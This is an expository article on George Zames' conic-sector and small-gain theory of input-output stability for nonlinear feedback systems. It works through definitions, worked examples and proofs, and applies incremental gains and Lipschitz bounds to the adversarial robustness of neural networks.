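# Zames' conic sectors: input-output stability of nonlinear systems and the robustness of neural networks

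## The stability problem that Zames set out to solve

Input-output stability theory is a part of control engineering that analyzes a system through the signals that enter and leave it, without a model of its interior. George Zames, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the theory much of its lasting form in a two-part paper published in 1966. One of the paper's tools is the conic sector, a limit on how far a system's output can differ from a fixed multiple of its input. Control engineers use such limits to prove that signals stay bounded in feedback loops with nonlinear parts. More recently, researchers have applied the same inequalities to neural networks, where a very small change to an input can change the network's answer.

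### Systems and loops

A signal is a quantity that varies over time, such as a voltage or the pitch angle of an aircraft, or a list of such quantities. A system turns an input signal $u$ into an output signal $y$. One can usually think of a system as a map, $y = H(u)$, but Zames used the looser idea of a relation, the set of all pairs $(u, y)$ that can occur together. Nagira, Hosoe and Hagiwara point out in *Causality of General Input-Output Systems and Extended Small-Gain Theorem* that an input may then have several possible outputs, or none. The distinction between a map and a relation matters when two systems are connected in a loop.

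In a feedback loop, the output of one system $H_1$ passes through another system $H_2$ and returns to the input:

$$e = u - H_2(y), \qquad y = H_1(e).$$

Here $u$ is the external signal and $e$ is what remains of it after the subtraction. In a thermostat, $u$ would be the set temperature and $e$ the difference between that and the room's temperature. Falb, Freedman and Zames, in *Input-Output Stability A General Viewpoint*, describe the two-element loop as a model for many controllers, amplifiers and modulators.

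A loop can amplify far more than its parts do. Suppose the two elements multiply their inputs by constants, $k_1$ and $k_2$. Solving the two equations gives $y = k_1 u/(1 + k_1 k_2)$. With $k_1 = 0.9$ and $k_2 = -1$, neither element amplifies its input, yet the loop multiplies its input by nine, because the returning signal adds to the incoming one. If $k_1$ is 1 and $k_2$ is still $-1$, the equations reduce to $y = u + y$. Then no output exists for a nonzero input, and every $y$ is a solution for the zero input. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, in *Input–Output Stability*, use essentially this pair of elements to show that some loops are not well-defined systems.

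Delay can make a feedback loop unstable even when the feedback has the correcting sign. Suppose time runs in steps, $H_1$ doubles its input and releases it one step late, and $H_2$ passes its input through unchanged. Each element is stable on its own, but in the loop a single unit pulse at the start produces the output 0, 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on. Each correction arrives a step late and overshoots by more than the error it should remove.

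An unstable part can also belong to a stable loop. A system that obeys $y_t = 2y_{t-1} + e_{t-1}$ is unstable by itself, but if the loop feeds back $2y$, the doubling cancels and $y_t = u_{t-1}$. Stable parts are thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable loop, as Teel and colleagues note, so one has to examine the loop itself.

### Signals that may grow without limit

To speak of growth one needs a measure of size, a norm. The usual choice is the square root of the signal's total energy:

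$$\|u\| = \left(\int_0^\infty u(t)^\top u(t)\,dt\right)^{1/2}.$$

A pulse of height 3 that lasts four seconds has norm $\sqrt{9 \times 4} = 6$. In discrete time, a sum of squares replaces the integral. Engineers write $L_2$ for the set of signals whose norm is finite. When amplitude matters, the natural norm is instead the signal's largest absolute value.

A theory of stability must cover signals that keep growing, even though they have no finite norm. To handle such a signal $u$, we truncate it by setting it to zero after a time $T$, then take the norm of what is left, written $\|u\|_T$. The extended space contains every signal for which $\|u\|_T$ is finite at every finite $T$. It includes the exponential $e^t$, whose truncated norm is about 15,600 at $T = 10$. The function $1/(1-t)$ is excluded because it blows up at $t = 1$.

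Working in $L_2$ from the start would assume that the output has finite norm, which is what a stability proof must show. In the delayed doubling loop, for example, a unit pulse produces pulses that double in size without end. Delay doesn't change the norm of a whole signal, so $\|y\| = 2\|e\| = 2\|u - y\| \ge 2\|y\| - 2\|u\|$. Subtracting $\|y\|$ from both sides and rearranging gives $\|y\| \le 2\|u\|$, which would mean that the loop is stable. But the subtraction is valid only if $\|y\|$ is finite.

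The inequality holds for inputs whose outputs have finite norm. For example, the input 1, 2, 0, 0, … produces an output that is 2 at one step and 0 at all others. If the second entry is 2.001 instead, the output grows without bound. The false proof fails with truncated norms because $\|y\|_T$ equals $2\|e\|_{T-1}$, where the right-hand side covers one step less of the signal, so no bound on $\|y\|_T$ follows.

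Zames' approach was to allow signals that might be unstable and then show that the feedback keeps them bounded. *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability* (Chaffey, Kharitenko and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a later method by Alexandre Megretski and Anders Rantzer, who start from a loop known to be stable and deform it continuously into the loop of interest, checking that it stays stable throughout. The paper proves a version of their argument that needs no extended space but requires stronger assumptions about how each element responds to differences between inputs.

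### Gain, boundedness and continuity

The gain of a system is the largest ratio of output size to input size, over all inputs:

$$\gamma = \sup_{u \ne 0} \frac{\|H(u)\|}{\|u\|}.$$

Some authors also allow a constant offset, so that a system with a non-zero output at rest can still have a finite gain. Zames took the ratio on truncated signals. This gives the same gain as whole signals for a causal map, one whose present output does not depend on future input, but the two may differ for other maps. For example, a system whose output at each step is the next step's input has gain 1 on whole signals and infinite gain on truncated ones, because truncation can remove the input and keep the output. Zames did not assume causality, and Nagira and colleagues show that for general relations his definition can give arbitrarily larger values than the one later authors adopted.

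The incremental gain replaces sizes with differences:

$$\gamma_\Delta = \sup_{u_1 \ne u_2} \frac{\|H(u_1) - H(u_2)\|}{\|u_1 - u_2\|}.$$

The incremental gain is the largest factor by which the system can amplify the difference between two inputs. It equals the gain for a linear system, because the difference of two outputs is the output for the difference of the inputs, but the two can differ greatly for a nonlinear system. For example, suppose a gate passes its input wherever the absolute value is at least 1 and outputs zero elsewhere. Its gain is exactly 1, but one-second pulses of height 0.999 and 1.001 produce outputs of height 0 and 1.001, so the gate amplifies a difference of 0.002 about five hundred times. This factor grows without bound as the two heights approach 1 from opposite sides.

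Zames required a stable loop to be bounded, meaning that bounded inputs give bounded outputs, and continuous, meaning that small changes in input give small changes in output. The gate meets the first requirement but not the second. In the abstract of Zames (1966), *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, he announced three theorems that guarantee boundedness and a matching set for continuity.

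Continuity is the requirement that concerns small perturbations. Suppose a system has gain 1, and a disturbance of norm 0.01 is added to an input of norm 10. The gain only bounds the norm of the old output by 10 and that of the new output by 10.01, so the two outputs could differ by as much as 20.01. A smaller disturbance would barely lower this bound. An incremental gain of 1 limits the change in output to 0.01.

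Continuity and a finite incremental gain are still not quite the same. Chaffey and colleagues give the example of a loop whose forward element applies $-\arctan$ at each instant and whose return path feeds the output back unchanged. Neither part enlarges the difference between two inputs. The loop equations reduce to $y - \tan y = u$, and near zero the left side is approximately $-y^3/3$, so the output behaves like the cube root of $-3u$. A one-second pulse of height 0.001 produces an output of height about −0.144, a magnification of 144. At height 0.000001 the magnification is about 14,400. For these pulses the output shrinks to zero with the input, but no finite number bounds the ratio of output to input. To know how much a perturbation can change the output, one needs the incremental gain.

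### From Lyapunov to the papers of 1966

By the 1930s, engineers had a good stability test for linear feedback loops. Harry Nyquist and Hendrik Bode of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the tools to analyze the feedback amplifier that their colleague Harold Black had invented in 1927. Nyquist's criterion uses a curve in the complex plane that shows how much a linear system amplifies and delays a sine wave of each frequency. The loop's stability depends on how that curve passes the point −1.

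Nyquist's theory does not apply to a feedback loop with even one nonlinear part, such as a valve that saturates or a motor with a dead zone. The standard version of this problem is named after the Soviet engineer Anatoly Lur'e. In it, a linear, time-invariant system is in feedback with a single static nonlinearity, and we know only the range in which the nonlinearity's graph lies. The problem is to find conditions under which the loop is stable for every nonlinearity in that range.

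One approach, from Aleksandr Lyapunov's work on differential equations, is to find a function of the system's state that, somewhat like energy, decreases along every possible motion. The state is the set of internal variables that together determine the system's future. If such a function exists, the system settles. But the method requires equations for the system's internal dynamics and gives no general way to find the function. Vasile Popov found a different kind of condition for Lur'e's problem, which engineers could check from the frequency response of the linear part.

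At Bell Laboratories, Irwin Sandberg was dissatisfied for similar reasons. In *A Frequency-Domain Condition for the Stability of Feedback Systems* (1964), he observed that Lyapunov's techniques had not produced a definitive theory for even the simplest nontrivial loops with a time-varying nonlinearity. He praised Nyquist's test because it helps engineers improve a design and works from measurements when a system is too complicated to analyse. A companion note of the same month, *A Condition for the L8-Stability of Feedback Systems* (1964), gave a sufficient condition for bounded inputs to produce bounded outputs, and *Some Stability Results Related to Those of V. M. Popov* (1965) connected his input-output results to Popov's. The two traditions overlapped, and Narendra and Taylor later used Lyapunov's method to derive frequency-domain criteria in *Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Time-Varying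 Systems*.

According to *The Legacy of George Zames* (1998), a memorial essay by friends, Zames got the idea of using functional analysis, the study of spaces whose points are functions, from a graduate course at MIT. His 1960 doctoral thesis already defined the gain of a system and studied when a feedback loop has exactly one solution. He also had reason to avoid state models, which suit systems whose physics is known exactly, such as a body obeying Newton's laws. For an amplifier with many imperfect stages, even the number of state variables depends on which small effects the engineer leaves out. A rough statement about inputs and outputs remains true despite such omissions. Zames hoped to judge a system's behaviour "even without knowing details of internal structure".

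Zames published a first account in 1964, the same year as Sandberg, and the full theory in two parts in 1966. Part I, published in April, contains the general theorems, which do not assume linearity or time invariance. Part II, published in July, applies them to a loop with one nonlinear element, the setting Lur'e studied.

Researchers later favoured boundedness. According to *On the incremental form of dissipativity* (Sepulchre, Chaffey and Forni, 2022), incremental analysis dominated the 1960s and 1970s, then lost ground to the study of deviations from a single equilibrium, which was the focus of textbooks for the next two decades. Studying those deviations is often enough when the aim is to keep a machine near one operating point. Sepulchre and colleagues attribute part of the renewed interest in incremental properties to optimisation and machine learning, citing for the latter a 2014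 paper on neural networks by Christian Szegedy and colleagues.

### Neural networks as maps without time

A feedforward neural network takes a list of numbers $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Layer $k$ multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W_k$, adds a vector of biases $b_k$, and applies a fixed scalar function $\varphi$, the activation, to every entry:

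$$z_0 = x, \qquad z_k = \varphi(W_k z_{k-1} + b_k), \qquad f(x) = W_\ell z_{\ell-1} + b_\ell.$$

The most common activation is ReLU, $\varphi(s) = \max(0, s)$. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. In a classifier, $f(x)$ contains one score per class, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest score.

Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make image classifiers err with changes too small for a person to see. Such a change, called an adversarial perturbation, is a vector $\delta$ of small norm chosen so that the decision at $x + \delta$ differs from the decision at $x$. Random noise of the same size usually leaves the decision unchanged. A score that weights 10,000 pixels by 0.05 or −0.05 each shows why. If every pixel moves by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the contributions add up to 5. The perturbation has Euclidean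 length 1, so the score moves five times as far as the input. If the pixels moved in random directions instead, their contributions would mostly cancel.

Because $f$ does not depend on time, truncation and the extended space are unnecessary, and the norm is ordinary Euclidean length. Zames' two requirements still make sense, but a ReLU network with finite weights meets both even before training. Its output is finite for every finite input, and it is continuous because each of its layers is. The remaining question is how large its incremental gain is. For static maps, this gain is called the Lipschitz constant, and *Graphical Nonlinear System Analysis* (Chaffey, Forni and Sepulchre, 2021) gives the two terms as names for the same property. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1,000 is stable in Zames' yes-or-no sense but may still have no useful robustness to adversarial inputs.

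Differences also suit networks because the biases usually make $f(0)$ nonzero, so the plain ratio $\|f(x)\|/\|x\|$ grows without bound as $x$ approaches zero. In the difference $f(x_1) - f(x_2)$ the last bias cancels, and the earlier biases cancel in the differences between pre-activations.

A network can also act on signals by applying $f$ to the input's value at each instant. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, the gap between two outputs is at most $L$ times the gap between the inputs at every moment. Squaring this inequality and integrating over time shows that the incremental gain on whole signals is also at most $L$, so a Lipschitz bound computed for a network on its own still bounds its incremental gain inside a feedback loop.

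## The conic sector: centre, radius and slopes

A gain limits the size of an output but not its direction. The systems $y = 3u$ and $y = -3u$ both have gain 3, although the second reverses the sign of every input. In a feedback loop, that sign can determine whether the output corrects an error or adds to it. A conic sector includes information about direction because it compares the output with a fixed multiple of the input instead of with zero.

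### Zames' definitions

Let $c$ be any real number and let $r \ge 0$. In the terminology of Zames, a system is interior conic if every input $u$ and its output $y$ satisfy

$$\|y - cu\|_T \le r\,\|u\|_T \quad \text{for every } T.$$

The system is exterior conic if the opposite inequality, $\|y - cu\|_T \ge r\|u\|_T$, always holds. The number $c$ is the centre of the cone and $r$ is its radius.

For example, the discrete-time system $y_t = 2u_t + u_{t-1}$, with no input before the start, is interior conic with centre 2 and radius 1. Subtracting $2u$ from the output leaves the input delayed by one step, and a delay cannot increase a norm. The system $y = 5u$ is exterior to the same cone because $y - 2u = 3u$, which has three times the input's norm.

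Both definitions have an incremental version. Take two inputs $u_1$ and $u_2$ with outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$, write $\Delta u = u_1 - u_2$ and $\Delta y = y_1 - y_2$, and apply the same inequality to the differences. A system is incrementally interior conic if

$$\|\Delta y - c\,\Delta u\|_T \le r\,\|\Delta u\|_T$$

for every pair of inputs and every $T$, and incrementally exterior conic if the opposite inequality always holds.

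Zames' 1966 paper uses the plain cone in its theorem on boundedness and the incremental cone in its theorem on continuity. Later papers quote the form they need and often omit the word "incremental", so the same name can stand for two different conditions. *Sampling Strategies for Data-Driven Inference of Input-Output System Properties* (Koch, Montenbruck and Allgöwer, 2019) cites Zames for the plain inequality. Machine-learning papers quote the incremental one. For example, *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff, 2019) credits Zames with a definition of "interior conic" that contains only $\Delta u$ and $\Delta y$.

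The calculations in the next few paragraphs use the plain form and omit the subscript $T$. They also hold for differences, with $\Delta u$ and $\Delta y$ in place of $u$ and $y$.

### From centre and radius to slopes

The cone has a second description in terms of its edges, $a = c - r$ and $b = c + r$. It needs the inner product of two signals,

$$\langle u, y \rangle = \int_0^\infty u(t)^\top y(t)\,dt,$$

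which for ordinary vectors is the dot product. Since $\|u\|^2 = \langle u, u\rangle$, squaring the conic inequality and moving everything to one side gives

$$\|y\|^2 - 2c\,\langle u, y\rangle + (c^2 - r^2)\|u\|^2 \le 0.$$

Now expand the product

$$\langle y - au,\; y - bu\rangle = \|y\|^2 - (a+b)\langle u, y\rangle + ab\,\|u\|^2.$$

Because $a + b = 2c$ and $ab = (c-r)(c+r) = c^2 - r^2$, the two expressions are identical. So $\|y - cu\| \le r\|u\|$ holds exactly when $\langle y - au, y - bu\rangle \le 0$. Reversing both inequalities gives the condition for the exterior cone.

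For a static scalar function $f$, the condition means that the graph of $f$ lies between the lines $y = ax$ and $y = bx$. This region is a double wedge with its point at the origin, hence the word "sector". Teel and colleagues also let the function change over time, provided its graph stays in the wedge. Squaring the inequality at each instant and integrating over time shows that the signals satisfy the conic inequality.

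For a system with memory, the wedge is only an illustration, since the input and output at a single step can fall outside it. If the input to $y_t = 2u_t + u_{t-1}$ is 1 followed by zeros, the output is 2, 1, 0, 0 and so on. At the second step the input is 0 and the output is 1, and no wedge with finite slopes contains that point. The whole input and output signals still satisfy the cone condition with slopes 1 and 3.

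Stability theorems often require a system to lie inside its cone with some margin. *Interior-Conic Polytopic Systems Analysis and Control* (2019) calls a system strictly interior conic if it also fits a narrower cone, with both slopes moved inward by some positive amount.

### Limits on size and direction

The triangle inequality turns a cone into a bound on the gain:

$$\|y\| \le \|cu\| + \|y - cu\| \le (|c| + r)\,\|u\|.$$

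The same inequality also gives the lower bound $\|y\| \ge (|c| - r)\|u\|$. When $a$ is positive, the factor $|c| - r$ equals $c - r = a$, so the output's norm is at least $a$ times the input's. The incremental form, $\|\Delta y\| \ge a\|\Delta u\|$, means that different inputs always have different outputs. If two outputs differ by at most $\delta$, their inputs differ by at most $\delta/a$.

A cone also limits the angle $\theta$ between input and output, defined by $\cos\theta = \langle u, y\rangle / (\|u\|\|y\|)$. Think of $u$ as an arrow. The output has to lie in a ball around the point $cu$ with radius $r\|u\|$. If $c > r$, the ball leaves out the origin, and the output can't point in every direction. The shortest distance from $cu$ to the line through the origin and $y$ is $c\|u\|\sin\theta$. Since $y$ is itself a point on that line, $\|y - cu\|$ is at least this large, and therefore

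$$\sin\theta \le \frac{r}{c}.$$

Equality occurs where a line from the origin is tangent to the ball, and the output's norm there is $\sqrt{c^2 - r^2}\,\|u\| = \sqrt{ab}\,\|u\|$. If $r$ is larger than $|c|$, the origin lies inside the ball and every angle is possible.

The system $y_t = 2u_t + u_{t-1}$ reaches all three limits, apart from effects at the two ends of the signal that become negligible as the signal gets longer. Its slopes are 1 and 3. A constant input comes out three times as large, and an input that alternates between 1 and −1 comes out unchanged. An input that repeats 1, −½, −½ gives the greatest angle between input and output. Its output repeats 1.5, 0, −1.5. Over one period, $\langle u, y\rangle = 2.25$, $\|u\|^2 = 1.5$ and $\|y\|^2 = 4.5$, so $\cos\theta = 2.25/\sqrt{6.75} \approx 0.866$. The angle is therefore 30 degrees, the maximum given by $\sin\theta = 1/2$.

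For a sine wave passing through a linear system, this angle is the phase shift, the fraction of a cycle by which the output leads or lags the input. For a change of phase with no change in amplitude, Safonov and Athans (1979) give the angle as $2\arcsin(r/2c)$ in *A Multiloop Generalization of the Circle Criterion for Stability Margin Analysis*. This is the angle at which a point on a circle of radius $c$ has moved a straight-line distance $r$ from where it started. With $c = 2$ and $r = 1$, it is about 29 degrees. Only outputs smaller than $2u$ can have angles between this value and the sector's maximum of 30 degrees.

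### Gain and passivity as special cones

When $c = 0$, the conic inequality is $\|y\| \le r\|u\|$, so a gain bound is a cone with slopes $-r$ and $r$. The cone is symmetric about zero, so a gain bound does not restrict the direction of the output relative to the input.

Passivity comes from the opposite extreme. A system is passive, or positive in Zames' vocabulary, if $\langle u, y\rangle \ge 0$ for every input. As Teel and colleagues explain, the word comes from circuits. If the input is a voltage and the output a current, the inner product is the energy that the circuit absorbs, and a passive circuit never delivers more than it has taken in. To reach this condition from a cone, set $a = 0$ and divide the slope inequality by $b$:

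$$\langle u, y\rangle \ge \frac{1}{b}\|y\|^2.$$

As $b$ grows without limit, the right-hand side tends to zero. The centre and radius both equal $b/2$, so the ball containing the output grows to fill the half-space on the input's side of the origin.

Passivity is a limit of these cones and a weaker condition than any of them. For example, a map that rotates vectors in the plane by 90 degrees has gain 1 and is passive, because $\langle u, y\rangle = 0$ for every input. But it fails the condition $\|y\|^2 \le b\langle u, y\rangle$ for every finite $b$, because the right-hand side is always zero.

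A passive system need not even have a finite gain. An integrator, whose output is the running total of its input, has $u = dy/dt$, so that $\int_0^T uy\,dt = y(T)^2/2$, which is never negative. A short pulse leaves the output at a constant level forever, so no gain bound holds. An exterior cone does hold, though. Expanding the square shows that

$$\|y + 2u\|_T^2 = \|y\|_T^2 + 4\langle u, y\rangle_T + 4\|u\|_T^2 \ge 4\|u\|_T^2,$$

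so the integrator is exterior conic with centre −2 and radius 2. Exterior cones can describe parts that are unstable on their own, and the conic theorem for feedback loops pairs such a part with one that is interior conic.

All these conditions have the form

$$m_1\|u\|^2 + 2m_2\langle u, y\rangle + m_3\|y\|^2 \ge 0$$

for some choice of three numbers. Cyrus and Lessard (2021), in *Generalized Necessary and Sufficient Robust Boundedness Results for Feedback Systems*, use this form to derive the classical results from one algebraic theorem. Their theorem needs only an inner product and no notion of time, so it applies to static maps as well as to signals.

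| Condition | Slopes | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | $m_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior conic | $a$ and $b$ | $-ab$ | $(a+b)/2$ | $-1$ |
| Exterior conic | $a$ and $b$ | $ab$ | $-(a+b)/2$ | $1$ |
| Gain at most $\gamma$ | $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ | $\gamma^2$ | $0$ | $-1$ |
| Passive | $0$ and no upper limit | $0$ | $1/2$ | $0$ |

### The passivity form with two parameters

Some authors write the cone as a strengthened or weakened version of passivity. If $a + b$ is positive, dividing the slope inequality by it gives

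$$\langle u, y\rangle \ge \delta\|y\|^2 + \nu\|u\|^2, \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{a+b}, \qquad \nu = \frac{ab}{a+b}.$$

Rahnama and colleagues derive these two expressions in incremental form and use $\delta$ and $\nu$ as settings for the layers of a neural network. For example, the sector from 0 to 1 has $\delta = 1$ and $\nu = 0$. A plain gain bound cannot be written this way because its slopes add to zero.

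The two parameters are not independent. Since $(a+b)^2 - 4ab = (a-b)^2 \ge 0$,

$$\delta\nu = \frac{ab}{(a+b)^2} \le \frac{1}{4}.$$

Rahnama and colleagues include this limit in their definition. A larger product $\delta\nu$ would rule out every nonzero signal. For positive $\delta$ and $\nu$, the right-hand side of the passivity form is at least $2\sqrt{\delta\nu}\,\|u\|\|y\|$. If $\delta\nu > 1/4$, this exceeds $\|u\|\|y\|$, the largest value the inner product of $u$ and $y$ can take.

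Solving for the centre and radius gives

$$c = \frac{1}{2\delta}, \qquad r = \frac{\sqrt{1 - 4\delta\nu}}{2\delta}.$$

As $\delta\nu$ approaches 1/4, the radius shrinks to zero, slowly at first and then abruptly, and at the limit the system can only multiply its input by $c$. With $\delta = 1$, the slopes are 0 and 1 at $\nu = 0$, 0.4 and 0.6 at $\nu = 0.24$, and both 0.5 at $\nu = 0.25$. When $\delta\nu$ is positive, it also determines the greatest angle, because $\cos\theta \ge 2\sqrt{\delta\nu}$. The system with slopes 1 and 3 has $\delta = 1/4$ and $\nu = 3/4$, so $\cos\theta \ge 2\sqrt{3/16} \approx 0.866$, and the greatest angle is again 30 degrees.

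Rahnama and colleagues take a larger $\delta$ to mean a smaller upper slope $b$. This is right if the lower slope stays fixed, but $\delta$ alone determines only the sum of the slopes. The sector from 0 to 1 has $\delta = 1$, while the sector from −3 to 3.5 has $\delta = 2$ and permits a gain three and a half times as large. If $\nu$ is zero or positive, one can discard the term $\nu\|u\|^2$ and conclude that $\|y\| \le \|u\|/\delta$. If $\nu$ is negative, one cannot discard the term, and the gain bound is $b = (1 + \sqrt{1 - 4\delta\nu})/(2\delta)$.

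### A cone on values does not limit changes

Consider the function

$$f(x) = \frac{x\,(1 + \sin x^2)}{2}.$$

The factor $(1 + \sin x^2)/2$ always lies between 0 and 1, so $f$ lies in the sector from 0 to 1 and its gain is at most 1. Its derivative is

$$f'(x) = \frac{1 + \sin x^2}{2} + x^2\cos x^2.$$

Wherever $x^2$ is a multiple of $2\pi$, the derivative of $f$ is $1/2 + x^2$. At $x = \sqrt{200\pi} \approx 25.07$ the slope is about 629, so moving the input by 0.001 moves the output by about 0.629. At ten times that input, the slope is about 62,800. The slope is unbounded, so $f$ belongs to no incremental cone.

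Like the gate with gain 1 discussed earlier, this function magnifies small differences without limit, but it is smooth, whereas the gate jumps. Its graph oscillates between the lines $y = 0$ and $y = x$. As $x$ grows, the lines move farther apart and the oscillations become faster.

An incremental cone on $f$ is possible if the inputs stay within a known range. The derivative never exceeds $1 + x^2$ in absolute value, so for inputs between −1 and 1 the incremental gain is at most 2. This bound can suffice for a network whose inputs are pixel values between fixed limits, but it is not guaranteed to hold outside the range.

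The incremental condition does not imply the plain one either. The function $f(x) = x + 1$ has $\Delta y = \Delta x$, so it satisfies the incremental condition with centre 1 and radius 0, but it lies in no plain cone because $f(0) \neq 0$. If a function maps zero to zero, however, setting the second input to zero turns the incremental inequality into the plain one with the same $c$ and $r$.

A differentiable scalar function $f$ is incrementally conic with slopes $a$ and $b$ exactly when $a \le f'(x) \le b$ everywhere. This follows from the mean value theorem, by which the ratio $\Delta y/\Delta x$ always equals the derivative at some intermediate point.

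### Centres that are matrices

The expression $y - cu$ and the inner product $\langle u, y\rangle$ make sense only if $y$ and $u$ have the same number of entries. Most neural networks don't meet this requirement. For example, a classifier might turn an image of 784 pixels into ten scores.

Adding 774 zeros to the list of scores would give a nearly useless cone. A linear map from 784 numbers to ten sends some nonzero input changes to zero. For such a change the condition becomes $|c|\|\Delta u\| \le r\|\Delta u\|$, so $r \ge |c|$. The lower slope therefore cannot be positive, and the angle bound disappears. The padding would also pair the first score with the first pixel only because each comes first in its list.

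A matrix centre solves the problem. Let $K$ be a matrix with as many rows as the output has entries and as many columns as the input has, and require

$$\|\Delta y - K\Delta u\| \le r\,\|\Delta u\|.$$

Both terms on the left now have the dimension of the output. The triangle inequality bounds the incremental gain by $\|K\| + r$, where $\|K\|$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $K$ stretches a vector. As before, squaring the condition gives a quadratic inequality, with matrix blocks in place of the three numbers in the table. Cyrus and Lessard note that their theorem extends to unequal dimensions in this way.

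For a differentiable map, the Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix of partial derivatives, replaces the slope. The incremental condition holds on all inputs exactly when $\|J(x) - K\| \le r$ for every $x$. Integrating $J - K$ along the straight line between two inputs proves that this bound is sufficient, and letting the two inputs approach each other proves that it is necessary.

A matrix centre $K$ can give a smaller radius than a scalar centre $c$, even when the input and output have the same dimension. If $y$ is $u$ rotated by 90 degrees, then $\|y - cu\|^2 = (1 + c^2)\|u\|^2$, so the best scalar centre is zero and the radius is 1. If $K$ is the rotation matrix, the radius is zero.

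Safonov and Athans generalised the plain form of the condition. They observed that Zames' cones are balls of systems, centred at a scalar multiple of the system that passes its input through unchanged. In their version, the centre and the radius are both linear systems. The permitted deviation can then vary with frequency and from one input to another, which turns the ball into what they called a "frequency-dependent egg". For a system with two inputs, an engineer could allow a deviation of a tenth of the signal's size on a well-measured channel and of the signal's full size on a poorly known one.

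### The smallest radius

A system that fits one cone fits many, since one can move the centre and widen the radius to compensate. The most informative choice is the centre that makes the radius as small as possible:

$$r_{\min} = \inf_c\; \sup_{u \ne 0} \frac{\|y - cu\|}{\|u\|}.$$

At $c = 0$ the quantity on the right is the gain, so $r_{\min}$ can never exceed the gain, and it can be far smaller. Suppose one amplifier's output always lies between 9 and 10 times its input, while another's is known only to lie between −10 and 10 times its input. A gain bound of 10 describes both. For the first amplifier the best centre is 9.5 and the radius is 0.5, so nearly everything about its behaviour is known. For the second the centre is 0 and the radius is 10, so even the sign of the output is uncertain. The designer of a feedback loop can account for the known multiple exactly and guard only against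 the remainder. Koch and colleagues point out that finding the smallest radius can therefore enlarge the set of controllers for which the loop is certain to stay bounded.

The best centre is unique for any system with a finite gain. For a fixed input, the squared ratio is

$$c^2 - 2c\,\frac{\langle u, y\rangle}{\|u\|^2} + \frac{\|y\|^2}{\|u\|^2},$$

which is $c^2$ plus a straight line in $c$. Taking the largest value over all inputs gives $c^2$ plus a convex function, and such a sum has exactly one minimum. Koch and colleagues prove this for linear systems, where the squared radius at a given centre is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, but the argument above does not need linearity.

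Their paper also shows how to find the smallest radius of a linear, time-invariant system without a model. An experimenter applies an input, records the output, reverses it in time, feeds it back into the system, and reverses the new output. Three such runs are enough to improve the centre and find an input whose output deviates more from it. For a general nonlinear system, experiments can only show that a radius is too small. An untried input may produce a larger deviation than those tested, so an upper bound on the radius requires knowledge of the system's structure.

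When the centre is a matrix $K$, the smallest incremental radius $r$ measures how far a map is from being affine (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). It is zero for an affine map. For any differentiable map, it is at least half the largest distance $\|J(x_1) - J(x_2)\|$ between two Jacobians, because both must lie within $r$ of $K$.

A small radius does not make a map robust, however. The map $y = 100u$ has radius zero but magnifies every perturbation a hundredfold. To bound the effect of a perturbation from a cone, one has to add the magnitude of the centre to the radius, and the sum can exceed the true gain. For example, if the system $y_t = 2u_t + u_{t-1}$ runs for only two steps, its smallest radius is still 1, at centre 2, which gives a gain bound of 3. The true gain is $(1 + \sqrt{17})/2$, or about 2.56.

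## Three theorems for feedback loops: small gain, conic sectors and positivity

A gain bound or a cone describes a single system. To prove that a loop is stable, one has to combine what is known about its two elements, and Zames gave three theorems for doing so. They use a loop with a second external input, because a disturbance can enter on either side of an element:

$$e_1 = u_1 - y_2, \quad y_1 = H_1(e_1), \qquad e_2 = u_2 + y_1, \quad y_2 = H_2(e_2).$$

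Setting $u_2 = 0$ gives back the loop with one input. The aim is to show that $e_1$, $e_2$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ have finite norms whenever $u_1$ and $u_2$ do.

### The small-gain theorem

Suppose $H_1$ and $H_2$ have gains $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ on truncated signals, and $\gamma_1\gamma_2 < 1$. Fix a time $T$ and follow the signal once around the loop, using the triangle inequality at each sum and the gain at each element:

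$$\begin{aligned}
\|e_1\|_T &\le \|u_1\|_T + \|y_2\|_T \\
&\le \|u_1\|_T + \gamma_2\|e_2\|_T \\
&\le \|u_1\|_T + \gamma_2\|u_2\|_T + \gamma_2\|y_1\|_T \\
&\le \|u_1\|_T + \gamma_2\|u_2\|_T + \gamma_1\gamma_2\|e_1\|_T.
\end{aligned}$$

Every signal in the extended space has a finite truncated norm, so we may subtract the last term from both sides:

$$\|e_1\|_T \le \frac{\|u_1\|_T + \gamma_2\|u_2\|_T}{1 - \gamma_1\gamma_2}.$$

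If $u_1$ and $u_2$ have finite norms, the right-hand side has a bound that does not depend on $T$. So $e_1$ has a finite norm too, and the two gains then bound the norms of $y_1$, $e_2$ and $y_2$.

For continuity, take two sets of inputs and subtract one set of loop equations from the other. The differences satisfy $\Delta e_1 = \Delta u_1 - \Delta y_2$ and $\Delta e_2 = \Delta u_2 + \Delta y_1$, which are the same equations as before. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are now incremental gains with a product below 1, the same four lines give

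$$\|\Delta e_1\| \le \frac{\|\Delta u_1\| + \gamma_2\|\Delta u_2\|}{1 - \gamma_1\gamma_2}.$$

For example, with incremental gains of 0.5 and 1.2, a disturbance of norm 0.01 in $u_1$ changes $e_1$ by at most $0.01/0.4 = 0.025$ and $y_1$ by at most 0.0125.

No better bound is possible from the two gains alone, because the loop with the constants 0.9 and −1 attains this one, with $y_1 = 9u_1$ and $e_1 = 10u_1$.

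The incremental theorem also guarantees that a solution exists, provided the elements are causal maps. Sending a guess $e_1$ around the loop produces a new guess, $u_1 - H_2(u_2 + H_1(e_1))$. Each pass multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most $\gamma_1\gamma_2$, which is less than 1, so on every finite interval repeated passes converge to the one signal that satisfies the loop equations.

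The plain theorem doesn't guarantee that a solution exists. Let $H_1$ be the earlier gate, which blocks values smaller than 1 in size, and let $H_2$ halve its input. The product of the gains is 1/2. Suppose $u_1$ is a pulse of height 1.2. If the gate is closed, $e_1 = 1.2$, which would open it. If the gate is open, $1.5e_1 = 1.2$, so $e_1 = 0.8$, which would close it. The equations therefore have no solution, and the theorem's bound on every solution holds only vacuously.

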